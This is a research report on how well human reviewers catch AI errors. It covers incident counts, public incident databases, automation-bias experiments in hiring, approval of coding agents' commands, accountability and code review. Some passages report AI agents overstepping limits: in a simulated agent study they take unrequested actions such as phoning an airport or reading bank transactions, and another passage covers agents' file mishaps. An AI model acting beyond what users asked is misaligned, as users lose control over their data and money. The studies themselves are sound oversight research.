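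EY could only compare companies with larger and smaller losses, because 99% of companies reported losses. At a rate of 8%, a survey would need a very large sample to compare incidents at companies with and without designated reviewers.

### Why a careful company may report more incidents

A company can only report the incidents it notices, and good reviewers notice more of them, so even an honest and precise count can make good oversight look bad. The companies below are invented.

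| | Weakly supervised company | Better supervised company |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 60 |
| Share the company noticed | 20% | 80% |
| Incidents it reported | 20 | 48 |
| Incidents nobody noticed | 80 | 12 |

The better supervised company had 40% fewer incidents but reported more than twice as many. In general:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed

If the weakly supervised company improved its monitoring until it noticed 80% of incidents, its reported number would fall only if it also prevented more than three quarters of its incidents, bringing the actual number below 25.

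The same thing happens at the fictional employer, whose screening system makes 500 errors a year. The engineer finds 50 of them, and the designated recruiter who takes over finds 300. Wrong decisions after review fall from 485 to 325, but a director who sees only the number of errors found might conclude that the system has become six times worse.

The difference nearly disappears if the employer records harmful incidents but not near misses. The recruiter corrects 270 of the 300 errors before any letters go out, so 30 known errors still do harm, compared with 25 for the engineer. These totals exclude the errors that nobody recognised, which do most of the harm under both arrangements.

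According to Stanford HAI's AI Index survey, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025. Over the same year, among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Policies may have helped companies notice more incidents, but companies may also have used more AI or used it in riskier ways. The survey data do not show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

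#### Estimating what a company missed

A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing two independent sources. Suppose the better supervised company finds 48 incidents through its own monitoring. Customers complain about 20 incidents, and the company had already found 16 of them, or 80%. If its monitoring catches the same share of all incidents, there were about 60 in total.

At the weakly supervised company, monitoring might find 20 incidents and customers might complain about 30, of which monitoring had found only 6. Monitoring therefore caught 20% of the incidents customers complained about, which suggests that the 20 it found are about a fifth of all incidents, or about 100 in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method underestimates the total if customers tend to complain about the incidents that are also easiest for the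 company to spot, which seems likely.

Comparisons between companies are more reliable for harm that comes to light even when nobody is looking hard for it. A payroll agent's missed payments are easy to count because employees soon notice when their wages do not arrive, but rejected applicants rarely learn that software misread their CVs. Comparisons also need to account for how much each company uses its system, because a company that screens 100,000 applications should expect more errors than one that screens 10,000 with the same system.

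Few companies seem ready to make such comparisons. In Gradient Flow's survey, only 16% of organisations had tools for reporting AI incidents, although 59% had a governance role or office. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 43% had an AI governance role or office but no reporting tool. Staff could still report incidents by email, but those reports are harder to count.

### Public incident databases

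Public databases collect incidents from many companies, mostly from news reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers cases where an AI system is implicated in an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment, a definition quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Human editors check each submission. Stanford HAI counts 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and notes that the database over-represents English-language media and prominent cases.

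The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects news stories in many languages. By January 2026 its six-month average was 326 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AIID recorded in the whole of 2025. Part of the difference comes from double counting. The monitor processes news in four-day windows and, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains, can create separate entries for one event when articles about it appear months or years apart. It also picks up articles that describe no specific incident, such as stories about a general trend.

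A third database, the AIAAIC Repository, held 1,009 incidents and 411 wider issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounts for 46.9% of its incidents and China for 5.9%. The harm people suffer from AI probably doesn't differ that much between the two countries, so much of the eightfold gap must come from where journalists and contributors look for incidents.

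A company's fame also affects which incidents get recorded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found more incidents in the AIID involving Tesla (39) and Facebook (36) than any other deployer. Newspapers cover a car crash or a fault on a huge social network, but hardly any would report that a 500-person employer had wrongly rejected an accountant's job application.

#### What the databases record about human review

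The databases contain very little about human review. The OECD monitor's search filters, visible in a link that Stanford HAI provides, include the industry, the type of harm and the system's level of autonomy, but not whether a person checked the output. The level of autonomy could show that a system was supposed to wait for approval, but not how long the person approving the output had to read it.

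An investigator would usually need internal records to find out why an incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. In one case in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, and the entry gives the technical cause as "distributional bias". With more information, investigators might have discovered whether the developer had given poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. The deployer is unknown in 23 AIID incidents, so investigators cannot ask it who should have been checking the system.

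The databases also miss most of the errors that reviewers catch. The AIID accepts near misses in principle, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that its reports come mainly from news and trade media. If a recruiter reverses a wrongful rejection, journalists are unlikely to hear about it. Aviation, where incident reporting has helped improve safety, inspired the AIID, but because the AIID relies on news stories, it mostly contains cases in which every safeguard failed.

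Better entries would still not show whether review works, because the databases contain no information about systems that caused no incident. Suppose a person had reviewed the output in 90 of the 362 incidents from 2025. Interpreting that number would require knowing what share of all comparable outputs people review, which nobody knows. If the share were a quarter, 90 would be about what one would expect if review made no difference. If it were half, one would expect 181, so the reviewed outputs would have caused far fewer incidents than expected.

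### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, since regulators can demand logs that journalists never see. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most powerful ones) to report serious incidents, and Article 73 requires similar reports from providers of high-risk systems. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, such duties should help outsiders identify the causes of incidents, which they cannot do while developers keep the reports to themselves. Whether they do will depend on how much of each report the authorities share.

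Reports required by law will also omit harms that don't count as a "serious incident", probably including a job lost because of a misread date. Providers can report only what they or their customers notice, so the companies with the best reviewers may send regulators the most reports.

This gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. A regulator could weaken that incentive by asking every company how it searches for incidents as well as how many it found. A company that reports 48 incidents and shows that its reviewers catch 80% of errors planted to test them has given much better evidence of safety than one that reports 20 and has never tested its reviewers.

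## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Company records leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Experimenters can count those too, because they know in advance which outputs are wrong or biased.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend money to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that showed how much borrowed money they would pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose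 had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a fair system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users followed its grades as readily as the other group followed the fair system's.

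Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the system put one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory system still reversed the gender gap. Professionals who chose alone favoured women, while those who used that system favoured men. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

The discriminatory system would probably have favoured men much more if it had made every choice itself. The professionals therefore reduced its bias, but apparently because they gave little weight to any AI advice, not because they recognised bad advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which fits these results. However, only a few euros were at stake, and adding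 up numbers is a rough substitute for a job.

People followed AI advice much more closely in an American résumé experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified and had similarly good work histories; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. Participants chose once without AI and three times with AI recommendations, which the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or completely biased towards one group.

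Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the system's recommendations for a well-paid job were completely biased, participants picked both candidates from the favoured group about 90% of the time. At that rate, each favoured candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance. Equal treatment would give all four a 75% chance. With moderately biased recommendations, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's.

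Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI system's bias unless it was obvious. But even when the system recommended only one group, participants favoured that group in 85% to 91% of selections. Some participants who rated the recommendations as poor also changed their choices to match them.

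This experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. Participants had four minutes to consider four similar candidates, so it was reasonable to use the AI's advice to break a tie, and no single selection was clearly wrong. Real applicants usually differ more. The two studies' results differ on how strongly people follow AI advice, but neither provides much evidence that people can tell biased advice from fair advice.

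*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that disagreement about what counts as fair also makes it hard to prove that automation bias affected a review. Tests with agents and code avoid much of this problem, because a command that deletes the wrong files is clearly a mistake.

### Approving an AI agent's work

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one of the largest tests with seeded errors. The company had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

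Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requested commands are harmless, but the gap suggests that users are willing to disagree with the agent when asked about the work they want done rather than a single technical step.

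People without a software background did better with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated agent that handled email, a trip and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but they also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

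The result depended heavily on the action. Of these 34 people, 30 let the agent telephone the airport without being asked, but only 12 let it read their bank transactions. Some may have welcomed the call, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

Faults are harder to catch when the code appears to work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check despite a defect in two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with results.

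| Study | Reviewers | What they reviewed | Bad outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who could program in Python | Code with a hidden defect | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people without a software background | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | 60% |

Skill explains some of the variation within the Python study. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so employers should not assume that people who use AI often will be good at reviewing its work.

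### Causes of missed errors and possible remedies

Reviewers usually miss errors for several reasons at once. A tired recruiter may trust the software too much, see few errors and have little time for each application. An employer still needs to tell these causes apart, because fixing one may not fix another.

#### Automation bias

In the Python study, participants missed a hidden defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence that their code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the review worked.

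One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others with 199 people. One of the others made people wait for the answer, and the other made them ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that lets staff choose the interface may lose the benefit.

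The evidence that explanations help reviewers is weaker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's answers to questions. Participants missed small but important errors when they could read a list of the agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

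Explanations may work better when people later learn whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies and found that people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when participants got both explanations and feedback on outcomes. They tended to do worse when participants got explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so combining explanations with feedback is promising but not an established remedy.

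The Python study offers some evidence that feedback helps. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got this feedback, though, so practice could also explain the improvement. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they lacked such feedback on their own performance and the AI's.

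An employer can easily provide feedback on a misread date, but not on how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. That feedback would have to rely on a second expert's judgement.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment with confidence scores, which show how sure the system is of each answer. The scores helped people trust the system more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. But people's decisions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give them a better one.

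#### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of an accurate AI system face the same difficulty because its errors are rare, and the difficulty grows as the system improves.

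Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers partly because errors were more common in their test. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command to find in a whole session. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the frequency of errors mattered. But if an employer's software is wrong 1% of the time, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than they would in a test where a third of the cases are wrong.

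A recent error can make people more alert, at least briefly. In the Python study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers found no difference when they compared all the hidden defects before and after a visible failure.

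If the short-lived effect is real, seeded errors could keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance, provided that reviewers learn about each error soon afterwards. The errors would also have to be frequent, since one a day would probably do little for a recruiter who reads forty applications.

#### Time pressure and habit

Participants in the Python study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Extra time may have helped them find the defect, but finding and repairing it also takes time, so an employer cannot conclude from these averages that doubling the time for each case would help reviewers catch more errors.

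Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Only three of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) read the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

Records of real work show a similar trend, though its cause is less certain. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on the software platform GitHub over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments on the code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews.

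Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. Their typical response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think work was piling up and reviewers were approving it out of habit. But the agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers could reasonably have approved more and commented less.

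Asking reviewers fewer questions can reduce the number of errors they catch. Yan let one group set standing rules to allow, forbid or require approval for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed each action individually.

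Most of these failures resulted from human decisions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Getting fewer approval requests did not make them answer more carefully, perhaps because setting the rules made them feel protected.

*Options, Not Clicks* describes redesigned requests that let users grant narrower permissions, which the software reused when a later action fell within their limits. Users granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary design, and the software handled 41.9% of actions without asking again. Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do after a careless click, but these results do not show that users read the requests more carefully.

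#### No independent information

Reviewers can hardly correct an AI system's errors without information beyond what the system used. In the Joint Research Centre study, the professionals saw only facts about the applicants that the discriminatory system had used. They could disagree with its grades, but they had no interviews or references that might reveal a mistake.

Requests for approval sometimes give users too little information to catch an error. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request left out information they needed. For instance, a request might show a command to run a script but not what the script would do, so even a careful user could not tell from it whether to approve.

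Staff with better information can catch bad advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard or read the allegations themselves, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

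The hotline study is important evidence because it comes from experienced staff doing their normal work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The hotline study shows that people do not always defer to a machine, though it does not show that staff caught every wrong score.

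The employer's best remedy may therefore be to show the recruiter the original application along with the screening software's summary and score. A recruiter who sees the two-column CV can notice that the software skipped a column.

#### Prejudices shared with the system

A reviewer who shares the system's bias may see nothing to correct. In the Joint Research Centre study, German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used the fair system, the discriminatory one or none, so the fair system did not stop them from acting on their own prejudices.

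Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said their role was to represent their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer would do little to reduce the prejudice, because it is already present in their first judgement.

Wilson and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first appeared to shift choices away from common stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. For Asian candidates, the shift meant being chosen less often for low-paid jobs. These results do not give employers good reason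 to rely on such a test to protect applicants.

Comparing outcomes across groups is more promising, because it can reveal a bias that the reviewer and the system share. It works only if whoever makes the comparison can also change the decisions or the software.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

The break-even condition described earlier is harder to meet when a system is very accurate, because the reviewer has few errors to correct and many correct outputs to wrongly change. Experiments suggest that this is a common problem.

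*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations where they were more accurate than the AI, but that adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was more accurate.

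*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the 2024 analysis, again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations, though they still beat people alone by 0.53. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which had suggested that the problem might be fading.

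The update used 1,955 measurements to test whether people do better with AI than alone, but only 171 of these also tested the AI by itself. Most of this research therefore can't show whether people improve the AI's results.

Whether combining human reviewers with an AI improves accuracy depends on what the employer used before. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. An employer that had relied on people would get 14 more right answers per hundred by adding the AI, while one already using the AI would pay for a reviewer and get four fewer.

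In the Joint Research Centre study, too, most of the professionals would have earned more by following either system every time, but they overrode the advice so often that they earned no more than colleagues without AI. The systems may have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants.

Reviewers can also have reasons other than accuracy to override a system, such as avoiding discrimination. The discriminatory hiring system predicted performance better than the fair one (91% against 85%), partly because it could use gender and nationality. An employer that judged overrides only by accuracy would count a recruiter's refusal to discriminate as an error.

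A weak reviewer may add little to a strong automated check for dangerous commands. In Anthropic's figures, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a specialist who knows the system well would probably catch more than the testers did.

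A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help if their errors differ from the system's. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports well-documented gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements. A recruiter could score each application without seeing the software's score, and a formula could then weight the two scores by the past accuracy of each source. But if the formula made the final decision, the recruiter would lose the authority to change that decision, and the employer might no longer meet the legal tests for meaningful human involvement.

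## Whether naming a responsible reviewer improves the review

Most experiments on missed errors compare interfaces or kinds of AI advice. Few compare people assigned a duty to review with people without one, although the fictional employer's recruiter and engineer differ in this basic way.

The argument for designation is that a person named as the reviewer feels accountable for the result and therefore works harder, that effort and training help them detect more errors, and that authority lets them get those errors corrected.

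An error must be detected and then corrected, so a low success rate at one step limits the gain from improving the other. Suppose extra effort raises a recruiter's detection rate from 60% to 70%. If the recruiter gets 90% of detected errors corrected, the share of all errors corrected rises from 54% to 63%. If the recruiter gets only half of them corrected, it rises from 30% to 35%.

### Accountability and effort

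People who work with an automated system may feel that it has taken over part of their responsibility. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

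Making people accountable seems to counteract this, at least in a laboratory. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports less automation bias in a similar flight simulation among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

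RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) appears to cite the 2000 result in its discussion of who should answer for the failures of people working with AI. The result is relevant, but it comes from a flight simulator and is about 25 years old.

An experiment much closer to the employer's situation found no such benefit. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to use an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants got high ratings despite lacking an essential qualification, and one got a low rating because the dashboard had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by looking beyond the overview page.

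Everyone read how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. Another read that the GDPR made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the ratings, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Right choices out of five, first job | Right choices out of five, second job |
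|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Basic and a warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Basic and a statement of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warned group opened significantly more detail pages than the group with basic instructions, but the group with stated responsibility did not. The three groups' choices did not differ significantly in quality.

Members of the responsible group nevertheless agreed more strongly than those given basic instructions that feeling responsible had led them to check the dashboard (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). The statement apparently changed how responsible they felt without measurably changing what they did. An employer that relied on their self-reports could therefore have overestimated its effect.

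The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. There was also little room for improvement, since even the group with basic instructions chose correctly more than four times out of five. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people do better when they have to answer for how they decide, and not just for the outcome. This doesn't explain their result well, because they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They suggest more convincingly that everyone in an experiment expects some kind of evaluation, so the groups may have differed less than a named reviewer and an occasional checker would at work.

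*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that accountability imposed by researchers had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance in a flight simulator. Pilots checked the automation more and made fewer errors if they already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this finding does not show that an employer can produce the same behaviour by assigning a duty.

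It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts, because most experiments are short and a recruiter has to stay careful for months. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation, and in both the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins tested 40 people without such a figure, and those who expected an interview afterwards shared resources with an automated partner differently from those who did not.

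The employer should therefore do more than add a line to the recruiter's job description. For example, each week a manager could pick five rejections the recruiter had confirmed and ask what the recruiter had checked in each. This would take perhaps half an hour, and the recruiter would regularly have to account for their work. It is still unclear whether this would improve detection at a real employer.

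### Training and authority

Telling people they must check a system seems less useful than teaching them the mistakes people make when using one. In another of Skitka's experiments for NASA, 144 students flew simulated flights alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.8 of the six. Students whose training also stressed that they must verify every instruction followed 3.3, which was not a significant improvement. Those who also learned about the typical errors people make with automation, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6.

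The training did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce. Reviewers can check a wrong recommendation once they know to question it, but when the software omits something, they have no recommendation to check. For example, a recruiter might learn to distrust low scores for two-column CVs and still not notice that the software had left an application out of the queue.

More checking does not necessarily produce better decisions. In the personnel experiment, participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, but the warning that made people open more pages did not significantly improve their choices. The people who check most may also be the most motivated or skilled, and a warning cannot give people those qualities. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did, so a warning may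 leave reviewers overconfident in their work.

We can learn little about authority from these experiments, because the participants could generally act on what they noticed. Field evidence suggests that formal authority is not enough by itself. Some managers discouraged the Polish employment advisers from using their authority, while staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline often departed from wrong risk scores even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. The organisation probably has to let reviewers use their authority, and an outsider cannot tell from a job title whether it does.

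### Individual and shared responsibility

One reason to name a particular reviewer is that people often work less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could check each one against the raw data while doing two other tasks. Some believed they alone were responsible for checking, while others believed they shared the duty with a partner and that only the team's performance counted.

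People working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, whereas those who thought they had a partner checked about 85. Counting a diagnosis as checked if either member of a pair checked it, pairs covered about 125 on average, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. If both members had checked 112 diagnoses, chosen independently, they would have covered about 137 between them. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked the diagnoses, not how many errors they caught.

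Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and did not expect individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Those who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and their combined results as pairs were better than one person's. In an experiment with 46 people, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had found a similar benefit from tracking individual performance.

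If sharing the work cut each of the employer's recruiters' detection rates by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, the pair would still catch about 70% of errors, compared with 84% if both had kept up their effort. Both figures assume that the recruiters' misses are unrelated. The employer could avoid much of the loss by giving each recruiter separate results from the seeded-error tests, because a single result for the pair would let one rely on the other.

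Skitka's experiment with pairs also found that a second crew member did not significantly reduce either kind of automation error. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation in which each person's reliability falls by about 15% with every added team member. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

Even a single reviewer shares the work with the software. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) summarises an experiment in which people inspected circuit boards either alone or after a robot had checked them. Of the five defects the researchers compared, people working alone found 4.2 on average and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked at almost the whole surface of each board and rated their effort as high, so the second group may have looked without paying full attention.

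Linda Onnasch, the study's senior author, expects the loss of motivation to be larger during long, routine shifts with little feedback, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*. This would apply to a recruiter who reads forty screened applications every day. But these experiments mostly involved inexperienced people and short sessions, and none compared a designated reviewer with an engineer who checks when they have time. They are better evidence for holding people individually accountable than for giving them a particular job title.

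A similar problem arises in teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to fix any file, helped more reliably than making every agent responsible. Naming a lead worked best when combined with a written safety specification.

### Formal and informal checking in software

Software companies have long kept records of who reviewed each piece of code and which faults appeared later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, used such records from the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured the share of changes to each component that was reviewed and how much reviewers participated. They used statistical models to account for other likely causes of defects, such as a component's size and complexity.

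Low review coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. This fits the distinction between effective and nominal review, because a component could have full coverage even if reviewers approved every change without discussion.

A replication by Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, casts doubt on the link between code review and later defects. They reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google Chrome. The apparent influence of review depended heavily on which other variables they included in the model, and models without any measures of review predicted defects as well or better. Files with many past defects tended to get changes without discussion and to have more defects later, so the difference in later defects may not come from the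 review.

Research on code ownership gives a different kind of evidence for naming someone responsible. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) found that components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 had more failures when many people had each made less than 5% of the changes, and fewer when one main developer had made a large share.

But the main developer in that study wrote much of the code, so knowledge of the code could explain the result just as well as a sense of responsibility. If knowledge is the main reason, the finding supports choosing the employer's engineer, who knows the screening software best, over an independent recruiter. The employer could get some of both benefits by naming the engineer to be responsible for technical repairs and the recruiter to review individual decisions.

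#### When AI writes the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 code changes by 802 developers at a company whose technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The data start in January 2024. By April 2026, when they end, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

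Each reviewer also had about twice as many changes to handle. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes.

Because each developer made twice as many changes, a constant reversal rate means about twice as many reversals per developer. Automated review may also have caught errors that people would have caught before, and the AI models improved during the study. He and colleagues did not compare developers with and without human reviewers, so the flat reversal rate cannot show that human review was unnecessary or that the company lost nothing by reviewing less closely.

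An unchanged reversal rate would be even less reassuring in hiring than in software development, because wrongful rejections tend to stay hidden, whereas developers often notice when a bad change breaks their software.

Records from public projects suggest that formal review can continue while reviewers contribute less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research and development projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, almost the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically lower for AI-assisted changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

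By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without AI and to 36% for changes with AI. Longer changes may explain part of the fall, because reviewers can discuss them without writing proportionately more comments. The share of changes without AI that had a review barely fell, so a manager who tracked only that share would have missed the drop in comments.

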